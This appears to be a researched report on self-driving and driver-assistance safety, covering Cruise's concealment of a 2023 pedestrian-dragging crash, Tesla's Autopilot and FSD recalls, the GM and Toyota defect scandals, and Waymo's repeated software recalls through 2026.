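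Early news reports blamed Cruise alone, and the fire department's statement did not mention the Nissan. Cruise had a 14-second video that proved otherwise, and its executives focused on correcting the story. One wrote that the company was "under siege". Shortly after midnight, staff drafted a line for reporters saying that the taxi "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian", which they did not yet know was false.

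They learned the truth over the next few hours:

- **2:14 a.m.** The full video became available, with 45 seconds of footage from nine cameras. Cruise's system did not alert anyone until 6:28.
- **3:45 a.m.** Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, told the company's crisis channel that the taxi had apparently moved with the woman underneath. The channel had 77 employees in it.
- **6:00 a.m.** More than 100 people attended a crisis meeting that discussed the dragging.
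- **6:45 a.m.** Senior leaders discussed it and decided not to change the company's public statement.

Well into the afternoon, Cruise staff kept giving reporters the "complete stop" line and showing them a video that ended before the dragging. One person interviewed said leaders feared losing credibility if they edited the statement. The vice president for communications wrote that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". When a *Forbes* reporter asked about the dragging on 5 October, Cruise chose not to answer. *Forbes* published the story the next day, citing a local politician.

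Engineers and safety staff also asked on 3 October whether Cruise should ground the fleet until it had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the cars' overall record did not justify grounding them, and the driverless service ran for another three weeks. Vogt called the crash an "edge case", and it was Cruise's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. But when they made the decision, Cruise knew that its cars might drive off with someone underneath, and it had no fix.

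### What each agency learned

Cruise's staff planned to play the full video for officials and answer any questions, an approach they described as letting the video "speak for itself". They knew the video showed the second movement, but nobody planned to raise it unless asked, even though a senior lawyer called it the "biggest issue candidly" in a meeting to prepare for the NHTSA briefing.

| Officials | First contact on 3 October | Full video |
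|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Cruise played the video over a poor connection; no discussion of the dragging | Shown on 3 October, with interruptions |
| NHTSA | The video kept freezing, and Wood paused it after the impact and did not resume; no mention of the dragging | Sent the same afternoon |
| California DMV | Cruise did not mention the dragging; the two sides dispute which video it played | Uploaded on 13 October |
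| CPUC | Cruise telephoned but left out the dragging; it says it offered the video, which the CPUC's analyst denies | Sent on 19 October |
| City transport, police and fire officials | The video played properly; officials asked about the movement and Cruise confirmed it | Shown several times on 3 October |

When the video worked, as it did in the meeting with city officials, viewers could see the dragging. Two of the Cruise employees present had never seen the video before, and one compared the moment the taxi moved again to a "jolt of lightning". But even a working video was a poor substitute for telling officials that the taxi had dragged the pedestrian, and after the earlier meetings Cruise had good reason to think that NHTSA and the DMV had missed the dragging.

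The DMV said the footage it saw ended when the taxi first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees who attended the meeting remembered playing the full video, with glitches, but one agreed with the DMV. A check of Wood's computer did not settle which account was right. Two people interviewed by Quinn Emanuel said a Cruise employee who had been in the meeting was relieved that the DMV had not asked about the dragging, and one of the two recalled a remark to the effect that "we dodged a bullet".

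The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency. On 10 October it asked Cruise for a longer recording, and on 13 October Cruise showed one that lacked the clearest camera angles. DMV officials insisted on the 45-second version, which Cruise uploaded that day. On 16 October the officials accused Cruise of misleading them.

Federal rules required Cruise to file written reports describing events before, during and after the crash. Its first report, on 3 October, omitted the dragging, and its second, a week later, repeated that account and said there were no updates. Bad internet connections cannot explain these omissions. A paralegal had drafted both reports with little supervision, although a deputy general counsel and the communications director approved a draft of the first. Cruise added the dragging only in its third report, in early November, after General Motors urged it to.

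### Did Cruise mean to deceive anyone?

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence "does not establish" that anyone at Cruise set out to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a basic misunderstanding of the company's obligations to them. Its best argument is that Cruise sent the full video to NHTSA and showed it to city officials on the first day, which a company planning to hide the dragging would be unlikely to have done.

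This is a good argument against a coordinated cover-up, but a much weaker one against the suspicion that some staff realised regulators had missed the dragging and were content not to tell them.

The review's finding on intent also does not cover Cruise's statements to the press. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, argues in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Cruise misled the public and that at some point this became intentional. The review supports his argument, since senior leaders knew the public account was incomplete, discussed correcting it and decided not to.

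Smith also questions the review's independence. Quinn Emanuel represented both Cruise and General Motors, which owned about 79% of Cruise. The firm quoted Cruise's internal messages at length but reported nothing about General Motors' internal discussions and almost nothing about General Motors' dealings with Cruise. It did not name or quote anyone at General Motors who urged the fuller report to NHTSA. Quinn Emanuel says Cruise largely operated independently, but without those details readers cannot judge whether General Motors had pressed Cruise to expand or what it knew in early October.

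Smith is similarly critical of Exponent's technical annex. He notes that the firm is known for working with defendants, and that the published version conceals even the number of cameras on the car. But he also complains that "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian" is an unfair summary because it leaves out the human driver who hit her and fled.

Ten months after the review, Cruise accepted a criminal charge that is hard to reconcile with the review's finding on intent. In *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the U.S. Attorney's Office announced in November 2024 that Cruise had admitted giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. The charge concerned the written report, while much of Quinn Emanuel's reasoning concerned the meetings. Companies also have reasons to settle that have little to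 do with guilt. Still, the review is more reliable on who knew what, and when, than on why they kept quiet.

### The suspension and the penalties

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect, on two legal grounds. One was that the taxi's behaviour raised concerns about whether Cruise's cars could respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians. The other was that Cruise's silence about the dragging had made it harder for the department to judge the cars' safety, which put the public at risk. Cruise could still test with safety operators in California, but within days it stopped driverless service everywhere.

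In November, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update, as Newsday reported. Cruise said the new software would have kept the taxi stationary after the collision.

The financial penalties came later and were small:

- The CPUC ordered Cruise to explain why it should not face sanctions for incomplete information and misleading public comments. Cruise offered $75,000 in January 2024. The eventual fine was $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.
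- NHTSA's *Consent Order*, from September 2024, imposed a $1.5 million penalty. Cruise also amended four crash reports to add missing details. The order lasts two years, with an optional third and quarterly meetings, according to Products Liability Law Reporter.
- Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors deferred the case for three years, on condition that the company cooperated and set up a safety compliance programme.

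NHTSA also required Cruise to report regularly on how far its cars drove, whether they had a person aboard and what software updates it made, according to GM Authority's *GM's Cruise to Pay $1.5M Penalty After Failure to Fully Disclose Traffic* (2024). This let the regulator follow a fleet whose software kept changing.

The three fines add up to about $2.1 million. The injured woman reportedly received a settlement of between $8 million and $12 million.

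Vogt resigned from Cruise, and the chief product officer and the head of communications also left. Cruise said nine more people left in December 2023, including leaders from the legal, government affairs and safety teams. The company cut 24% of its workforce the same month.

### Speed, concealment or cost

There is some evidence for the popular explanation that Cruise failed because it moved too fast. Koopman argues that Cruise removed its safety operators too early, apparently for business and publicity reasons. A person in the driver's seat could have stopped the taxi from moving off with the woman underneath. The company also kept its fleet running after the crash, and its wish to expand gave it a reason to avoid more bad headlines.

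The review contains no evidence that frequent software updates caused the crash. A company that updated its cars once a year could have written the same rule about pulling over, and its cars would have followed it for longer, whereas Cruise had a fix within about a month. Expansion alone doesn't explain what happened either, because Waymo got the same permission as Cruise in August 2023, ran driverless taxis in the same city and kept its permits.

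Cruise's concealment explains the suspension better than the crash itself does. Koopman considers the failure to disclose arguably the main reason that Cruise had to shut down its service. The DMV cut Cruise's fleet in half after the fire engine crash in August but let the service continue, which supports his view. The timing of the suspension is weaker evidence than it looks, because by the time the DMV learned that Cruise had kept quiet, it had also learned how dangerously the taxi had behaved. It cited both reasons, and the dragging might have led to a suspension even if Cruise had reported it at once.

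General Motors kept Cruise going for more than a year after the suspension and stopped funding its taxi business only in December 2024, a month after the criminal settlement. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. By then it had reportedly spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, far more than the company's fines.

Cost is therefore the most direct explanation for the closure, but it was linked to the crash. The suspension cut off Cruise's driverless fares in California and delayed its expansion, while its expenses continued and Waymo kept operating. General Motors might have been more patient if Cruise had still been carrying passengers and opening in new cities. It might have given up anyway, since robotaxis were expensive to develop even for a company with a clean record.

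## Recalls of driver-assistance software and the older automakers' record

A recall covers every car that shares a fault. The federal files on each recall record what the regulator found, what the company agreed to change and how many cars received the change. Like crash investigations, most of these files start from reported crashes, so they are poor evidence of how often a fault causes harm.

### How a complaint becomes a recall

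NHTSA's defects office looks for patterns in owners' complaints, news stories and the reports that companies must file on crashes in which driving automation was in use. If it finds one, it may open a formal investigation. The table shows the usual stages, with the dates for Tesla's Autopilot.

| Stage | What happens | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation | NHTSA gathers reports and asks the company for data | August 2021 |
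| Engineering analysis | NHTSA tests cars, studies crashes and compares rival designs | June 2022 |
| Recall | The company files a defect report and offers a remedy | December 2023 |
| Recall query | NHTSA investigates whether the remedy worked | April 2024 |

NHTSA can close a case at either of the first two stages without a recall. It must carry out an engineering analysis before it can pursue a recall, according to *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026). A manufacturer can file a recall at any time, and most do so without an order. Once a company decides that its cars have a safety defect, it has five working days to tell NHTSA. It must repair the cars for free and report regularly on how many it has repaired.

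These duties apply however the defect is repaired, so a fix that downloads overnight is legally a recall, just as replacing a brake hose is. In February 2023 Elon Musk called the use of the word for an over-the-air update "anachronistic and just flat wrong". He has a point about the word, since it suggests that two million people must drive to a dealer when most of them don't have to do anything.

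NHTSA had already written to Tesla in October 2021 that a manufacturer must file a recall whenever an update mitigates a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk. While NHTSA was investigating Tesla crashes into emergency vehicles, Tesla had sent out an update that helped Autopilot detect those vehicles' flashing lights, and had not filed a recall. Without the recall requirement, a company could change how millions of cars brake without telling their owners why, and outsiders would have trouble finding out whether the change worked. A new name for downloaded repairs would address Musk's complaint, as long as manufacturers kept the same duties.

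### Rolling stops and Full Self-Driving Beta

Tesla first recalled FSD Beta because an update released on 23 October 2021 could cause false collision warnings and sudden braking. Tesla began withdrawing the update the next day, and by 29 October more than 99.8% of the 11,704 affected cars had a corrected version. Sending software over the air let Tesla fix the cars faster than dealers could have, but it also put the faulty version on more cars in a weekend than dealers would have.

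In January 2022, after two meetings with NHTSA, Tesla agreed to recall 53,822 cars to disable their rolling-stop feature. Since October 2020, Tesla had deliberately programmed its beta software to let cars break traffic law by rolling through all-way stop signs at up to 5.6 mph if they detected no other road users nearby. Musk said there had been no safety issue because the cars slowed to about 2 mph and continued only when the way was clear. Tesla knew of no crashes, and human drivers often roll through stop signs too. But stop signs require a stop partly because drivers sometimes fail to see a cyclist or a child, and software can fail in the same way.

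In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with FSD Beta. NHTSA had found that the software could drive straight from a turn-only lane, enter a junction on a steady yellow light without due caution, or adjust its speed too little when the speed limit changed. It could also pass a stop sign without fully stopping, although a recall a year earlier was meant to end rolling stops. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but filed the recall. It reported 18 warranty claims that might be related and no known injuries.

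### The Autopilot recall and the crashes behind it

The recall of December 2023 was much larger. It covered 2,031,220 cars, every model Tesla had produced with any version of Autopilot. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes how the agency reviewed 956 crashes, reported up to August 2023, in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was in use. It set aside 489 of them, for instance because the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the data were too thin. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

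- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path. Thirteen of these were fatal, with 14 deaths.
- In 145, the car lost its grip, often on a wet road, and ran off it.
- In 111, the driver appeared to have switched off the automatic steering by accident, usually by turning the wheel, while the cruise control kept the car moving.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long an attentive driver would have had to react in 109 of the frontal crashes, those with good enough data to measure it. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those. It was visible for less than two seconds in only eight. In 82% of the 135 incidents where investigators could reconstruct the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These drivers had passed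 Autopilot's attention checks, as the driver in Williston had in 2016.

This is good evidence that the checks were too weak, but not that people crash more often with Autopilot than without it. NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining a weak check on attention with a system that did a lot of the driving and was easy to switch on. Tesla's design discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving, because Autopilot resisted when they tried to adjust the steering and switched its steering off if they persisted. The rival systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed.

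According to Electrek (2024), Tesla said in its defect notice that it disagreed with the findings but would add warnings. For the remedy, Tesla enlarged the warnings and moved them up the screen in two models. It checked attention more strictly just after a driver engaged Autopilot and near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings would lose Autopilot for a week. Tesla also added an option to engage the system with one pull of a lever instead of two, so that an accidental turn of the wheel would shut down steering and cruise control together, slowing the car noticeably.

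Four months later NHTSA opened a recall query. In *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), it said it was concerned about crashes in repaired cars and about its own preliminary tests. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) gives the details:

- Twenty repaired cars had crashed in the ways the agency had already identified.
- When testers covered the cabin camera, they could find no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began.
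- The single-pull option was off by default in cars already on the road. A driver could also switch it on or off at any time, even while driving.
- Tesla had since changed the sensitivity of one of the new attention checks.
- Tesla had sent out separate updates to reduce skidding on wet roads and collisions in high-speed turn lanes. Both related to the crashes under investigation, and neither was part of the recall.

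The 20 crashes are the least persuasive piece of evidence. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of these three types in about 13 months up to August 2023, or roughly 17 a month. The later count of 20 in a little over four months is much lower, but the two counts probably aren't comparable, because the later one was preliminary and some cars received the update late. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the remedy, which is needed to settle the question.

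Tesla's change to an attention check after the recall is more worrying, because a company can weaken a software remedy in a later update and the owner may never notice. A physical repair doesn't carry this risk. NHTSA didn't say whether Tesla's change made the check stricter or more lenient.

### Fog, red lights and school zones

In October 2024, after four crashes, NHTSA began to investigate whether Tesla's FSD could detect when glare, fog or dust had degraded its cameras' view. Tesla had added software to do this when it began to drop radar in 2021. By March 2026 the agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the analysis now covers 3,203,754 cars.

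In the crashes that investigators reviewed, FSD warned of poor visibility only just before impact or not at all. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) also describes Tesla's slow response to the fatal crash of 28 November 2023. Tesla reported the crash under the federal order on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, that update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or to which cars.

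In a further letter in July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA asked Tesla for any tests in poor visibility from before and after the company gave up radar. It also asked Tesla to define "regressions", a measure that appears often in the company's internal documents. In software, a regression usually means that a change has broken something that used to work. NHTSA also requested everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The title alone doesn't establish what Tesla's engineers believed, and the agency has not published the document.

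In October 2025, NHTSA opened a second investigation, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), which covers about 2.9 million cars. It began with 58 incidents of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In most of them, the car ran a red light or moved into an oncoming lane. Some cars stopped at a red light and then set off before it changed. Others drove straight on from turn-only lanes, one of the faults covered by the February 2023 recall. Tesla had since replaced most of FSD's driving code with a neural network, which may have reintroduced the fault. If so, a company that rewrites its software has to retest every past fix.

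NHTSA accepts that the driver of a Level 2 system remains responsible, but it is asking whether FSD sometimes acts so unexpectedly that even an attentive driver can't intervene in time. A driver whose car has stopped correctly at a red light and waited ten seconds has little reason to expect it to pull away before the light changes.

Several red-light incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has acted to fix the problem there. The agency doesn't specify whether Tesla corrected a general weakness or made a local adjustment, so it is unclear whether the fix helps people elsewhere. By December 2025 the agency had 62 complaints, 14 company crash reports and four media reports, according to *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). In early 2026 Tesla obtained five more weeks to review over 8,000 potential violations in its own records, Jain (2026)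 reports in *Tesla Buys Time On FSD Probe*. Many of these may turn out to be false alarms, but the agency's 80 reports were clearly not a full count.

The newest case involves Tesla's driverless taxis, which have no driver to hold responsible. A petitioner asked NHTSA in September 2026 to investigate whether they exceed the speed limit in active school zones, and the agency opened a file on 9 October. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists only four reports, three of them videos from social media, and no crashes. NHTSA must grant or deny the petition by about 21 January 2027, according to Lambert's *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (2026). The agency estimates the fleet at 1,000 cars, although Lambert suspects this includes cars Tesla has registered but not put into service. NHTSA is separately auditing how Tesla certified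 the Cybercab, its taxi without a steering wheel or pedals. Waymo, which has also had recalls, is under investigation over school buses, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026).

Some cases end with no recall. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that in July 2026 NHTSA closed a four-year-old evaluation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas. The agency said the demonstrated hazard to drivers was low, but that closing the case was not a finding that no defect exists.

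### General Motors' ignition switch

Two of the worst scandals in the auto industry's recent history happened at older automakers that spent years developing each model. This suggests that fast software releases are not the main danger.

General Motors fitted the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several other small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move the key out of the "run" position. The engine then stopped, the driver lost power steering and power-assisted brakes, and the airbags would not inflate if the car crashed.

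The engineer in charge of the switch approved it in 2002, although it fell short of the company's own specification. By 2004, before or soon after the Cobalt went on sale, engineers had received complaints that cars were stalling while moving. In 2005 the company considered fixes and rejected them as too slow or too expensive, though a better part would have cost about a dollar per car. It sent dealers a bulletin advising owners to take heavy items off their key rings. In 2006 the same engineer approved a stronger switch for new cars but kept the old part number, so colleagues who later investigated the crashes took years to discover that the switch had changed.

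General Motors began recalling the cars in February 2014, about ten years after the first complaints, and eventually recalled some 2.6 million. It initially acknowledged 13 deaths. Its victim compensation fund, which required less proof than a court would, accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries.

Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom the company hired to investigate, blamed incompetence and neglect more than a deliberate plot. He described committees that passed the problem along and a "GM nod", in which everyone in a meeting agreed to a plan and nobody meant to carry it out. But in a 2015 settlement with prosecutors, General Motors admitted that it had known since about the spring of 2012 that the switch could disable airbags, and had not told NHTSA for some 20 months. It paid $900 million, and prosecutors deferred the charges and later dropped them. They charged no individual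 employee. NHTSA had also fined the company $35 million, then the legal maximum, although its staff had declined to open an investigation in 2007 and again in 2010.

### Toyota's unintended acceleration

Some Toyota cars had two mechanical faults that could keep them accelerating. A loose or badly fitting floor mat could trap the accelerator pedal, and some pedals could stick by themselves. NHTSA asked about the mats in 2007, and Toyota recalled 55,000 of them without redesigning the pedal. In an internal presentation, Toyota later counted the limited recall as saving more than $100 million.

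In August 2009 a trapped pedal sent a Lexus out of control near San Diego, killing an off-duty highway patrol officer and three members of his family. Toyota then recalled millions of cars over floor mats and assured the public it had fixed the root cause. It already knew about a separate defect, sticking pedals, which it had begun to correct in Europe. It cancelled the equivalent design change in the United States and told staff not to put the cancellation in writing, so that NHTSA would not find out. Toyota recalled cars for sticking pedals in January 2010.

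The number of victims is disputed. By 2010 NHTSA had received complaints alleging 89 deaths, but it could firmly connect only a handful of those deaths to a known defect, including the four near San Diego. Many of the other drivers had probably pressed the wrong pedal. Toyota paid about $49 million in civil penalties in 2010. In 2014 it admitted misleading consumers and paid $1.2 billion under an agreement that deferred prosecution for wire fraud.

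Some people also suspected that software was at fault. NASA engineers studied Toyota's electronic throttle for NHTSA and reported in 2011 that they found no electronic fault capable of causing dangerous high-speed acceleration, but said they could not prove there was none. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury nevertheless found Toyota liable for a fatal Camry crash, after software experts described serious weaknesses in the throttle code. Toyota settled before the jury could award punitive damages. The physical cause of that crash remains uncertain, but the experts' criticism suggests that a long development cycle does not guarantee careful software.

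Both companies had enough time to test their products and enough information to recall them earlier. Their worst failure was hiding what they knew, as Cruise later did about a single crash. These are notorious cases from firms that sold many millions of cars, so they do not show that older automakers are generally as dangerous as software companies. But they do show that slow development is not enough to prevent such failures, and they suggest that concealment has more to do with money and internal politics than with how often a company releases software.

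### What remote updates change

The main argument for remote updates is that they reach more cars. Tesla had repaired 94% of the cars in the Autopilot recall by its report of July 2024, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025), and 98.8% by the report of January 2026. When owners have to visit a dealer, a quarter or more of recalled cars commonly go unrepaired. Downloads cannot replace an ignition switch, but they could have helped Toyota. It later gave many models software, already used by some rivals, that cuts engine power when the driver presses both pedals. A remote update could have delivered that software within weeks to any car with suitable electronics.

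However, software updates speed up only the last step of a recall, delivering the fix. The Autopilot recall came more than six years after the NTSB had asked Tesla for a better check on drivers' attention, because the company and its regulator took that long to agree that there was a problem. General Motors' engineers similarly took a decade to agree that they had a problem, though for worse reasons.

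Easy repairs may make a company less careful before release, because managers have less reason to spend another month looking for a fault that costs almost nothing to correct. A traditional carmaker that misses a fault must pay dealers to work on every affected car, which gives it a strong reason to test. Tesla's bad update of October 2021 and its release of software that ignored turn-only lanes are consistent with this concern, but they don't prove it, because outsiders have seen little of Tesla's testing. Recalls at older companies also show that expensive repairs can tempt a company to deny a fault.

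On balance, remote updates are worth keeping because without them more dangerous cars would stay on the road. The problem is what companies are allowed to do before and after an update. NHTSA could require them to show test results for a safety remedy, turn the remedy on by default, and report any later change that weakens it. It already asks Tesla for much of this, but only after opening an investigation.

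### Why recall counts cannot rank companies

In August 2026 Tesla recalled 20,349 cars because their headlights were too bright (Claims Journal, *Tesla Recalling 20,000 US Vehicles Over Excessively Bright Low-Beam Headlights*, 2026). A simple tally of recalls counts this the same as the Autopilot recall, which covered a hundred times as many cars and followed 14 deaths. Counting cars instead gives more weight to a trivial fault in a popular model than to a deadly one in a rare model. Larger companies with more models will also have more recalls, however careful they are.

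A low recall count may mean that a company looks less diligently for faults or reports fewer of them. General Motors did not recall cars over its faulty ignition switch in the years when the switch was killing people. In 2014, after the scandal forced it to search its files, it recalled about 30 million vehicles worldwide for various faults. Ford issued more than 100 recalls in 2025, a record for any carmaker. It attributed the increase partly to a deliberate effort to find and fix problems quickly, which could be true, though the explanation also favors Ford.

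Crash reports are also hard to compare. Tesla's cars can report a crash automatically, while most other makers of Level 2 systems rely on customer complaints. But Tesla mostly receives this data only when an airbag or similar device deploys, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in 18% of crashes reported to police. The agency therefore declined to rank Level 2 systems by report counts alone and examined the circumstances of individual crashes.

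Software also distorts recall counts, because a company that sends out a safety fix without calling it a recall lowers its total. It is more informative to compare how long each company knew about a fault before acting, what it told the regulator in that time, and whether the same crashes continued after the repair.

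## Waymo's repeated recalls and the 2026 freeway restriction

People usually regard Waymo as the careful self-driving company. It publishes its approval process, it kept its California permits when Cruise lost the right to run driverless cars there, and it reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. But it has also recalled its software eight times since early 2024, and in November 2026 California barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways.

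Waymo's recall files give unusually detailed timelines, including when the company's safety committees met and what they decided. But Waymo writes these timelines itself and chooses which events to include.

### Eight recalls

| Filed | Fault | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Misjudged the path of a pickup truck on tow; two cars hit the same truck | 444 |
| June 2024 | Drove into a utility pole in an alley | 672 |
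| May 2025 | Hit gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 |
| December 2025 | Drove past stopped school buses | 3,067 |
| May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for floodwater on faster roads | 3,791 |
| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones at speed | 3,871 |
| November 2026 | Entered and drove in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 |
| November 2026 | Did not respond properly to people directing traffic at junctions | 4,488 |

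Each of the later recalls covered most or all of Waymo's driverless cars, so the vehicle counts rise mainly because the fleet grew. Waymo recalled its cars twice for the freeway problem, which is why news reports give both 3,871 and 4,488 vehicles. The lower figure comes from the June filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and covers fifth-generation cars capable of driverless freeway driving. The higher figure comes from the November recall documents, as reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), and also includes the newer sixth generation.

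Waymo often files a recall after it has already fixed the software. Its May 2025 recall covered software older than the release of 7 November 2024, which had fixed the problem six months earlier, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025).

In the flood recall, by contrast, Waymo acted to protect people before it had a permanent fix. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected water that might be too deep to cross, and drove on at reduced speed. That day Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, and four days later it decided on a recall. It was still developing the permanent fix when it submitted NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) in May. Waymo could act this early because it controls its cars' operational design domain (ODD) and can shrink it within a day.

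### The school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a small stop sign on the side of the bus, is extended, because children may be crossing the road. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, near students getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA learned of this from a news report and opened an investigation on 17 October, which it describes in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

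Waymo traced the problem to a software update. Its cars were already programmed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. The new predictions could make a car waiting for a school bus wrongly calculate that it was in the way and drive on to clear the road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the priority-vehicle feature had not caused this behaviour before the August release.

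This is some of the clearest evidence in the self-driving record that an update can itself create a danger. Both features had a sensible purpose, and engineers who tested each one alone could easily have missed how they interacted.

On 22 September, Waymo's fleet monitoring detected an event that the company later recognised as the first known case. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to release a fix before the next scheduled update, and every affected car had it by 17 November. Eight weeks from the first known case to a complete repair is very fast compared with the decade General Motors took to deal with its faulty ignition switch. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the behaviour and no collisions.

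The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was still crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). According to The Robot Report, the district complained that five incidents happened after Waymo claimed to have fixed the software. Waymo took 12 days to update the whole fleet, so some of the cars involved might not yet have had the fix.

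The district asked Waymo to stop driving while students were going to and from school. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, an official in NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would comply (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo replied publicly that its fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). This was a poor decision, because the district had asked for a pause of a few hours a day in one city, and Waymo's flood restrictions the following April showed that it could keep cars away from particular places at particular times.

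On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board decided to issue a recall after considering how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The recall required no further work on the cars.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

Violations continued after the update. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside came upon a school bus picking up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then asked Waymo's remote assistance staff, who advise the cars, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

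The software had behaved correctly until remote assistance gave it bad advice, so the November update could have prevented this violation only by also stopping the car from asking for help or from accepting the answer. NHTSA had already asked Waymo in December, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), to describe the role of remote assistance around school buses and the criteria for letting a car proceed.

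Five human drivers passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. This supports Waymo's view that its cars should be compared with real drivers, who often break this law. But it doesn't excuse the company, which had promised that its cars would stay stopped and had a person checking the scene. The NTSB is investigating this and similar incidents in Austin, including one two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route, and has not yet determined a probable cause.

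On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into Waymo's school-bus remedy, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to Claims Journal, most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the remedy.

Most of the incidents came after the repair, but that may be because the period after it was much longer. The August release had been in wide use for only about two months before the repair, while nearly a year passed between the repair and the query. The rate at which cars passed stopped buses could therefore have fallen after the repair. To find out, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped buses the cars encountered in each period, a number it had already requested for each vehicle in December 2025. Even a large improvement would not make the remedy adequate if cars were still regularly driving past children boarding a bus.

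### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car without a safety operator hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The child, who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, suffered minor injuries. Waymo reported the collision to NHTSA the same day.

Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child. According to Waymo's model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If those figures are right, the car reacted well once the child appeared.

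NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution before the collision, including whether it kept to the speed limit, and how it behaved afterward. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency's opening summary, notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. A careful parent driving past the same school might have slowed to 10 mph before any child ran out. Koopman made a similar objection to Exponent's analysis of the Cruise crash.

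The NTSB is also investigating the collision. Neither agency has published final findings, so it is not known whether Waymo's car was at fault or whether it did better than a human driver would have.

### Construction zones, from Phoenix to San Francisco

Waymo had tested on California freeways for years before it began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars drove past ramp closure signs and into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had made changes to help its cars recognise and respond to closures.

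On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. Waymo said the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. This time Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day. One passenger, a Mr. Slade, told a television station that the company had offered him and his fiancée three free rides worth up to $40 each (The Washington Times, 2026).

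Waymo decided on 8 June to issue a recall and began installing new software on 16 June. The update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed a car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June. Local reports put the return in late July, perhaps because Waymo restored the service gradually.

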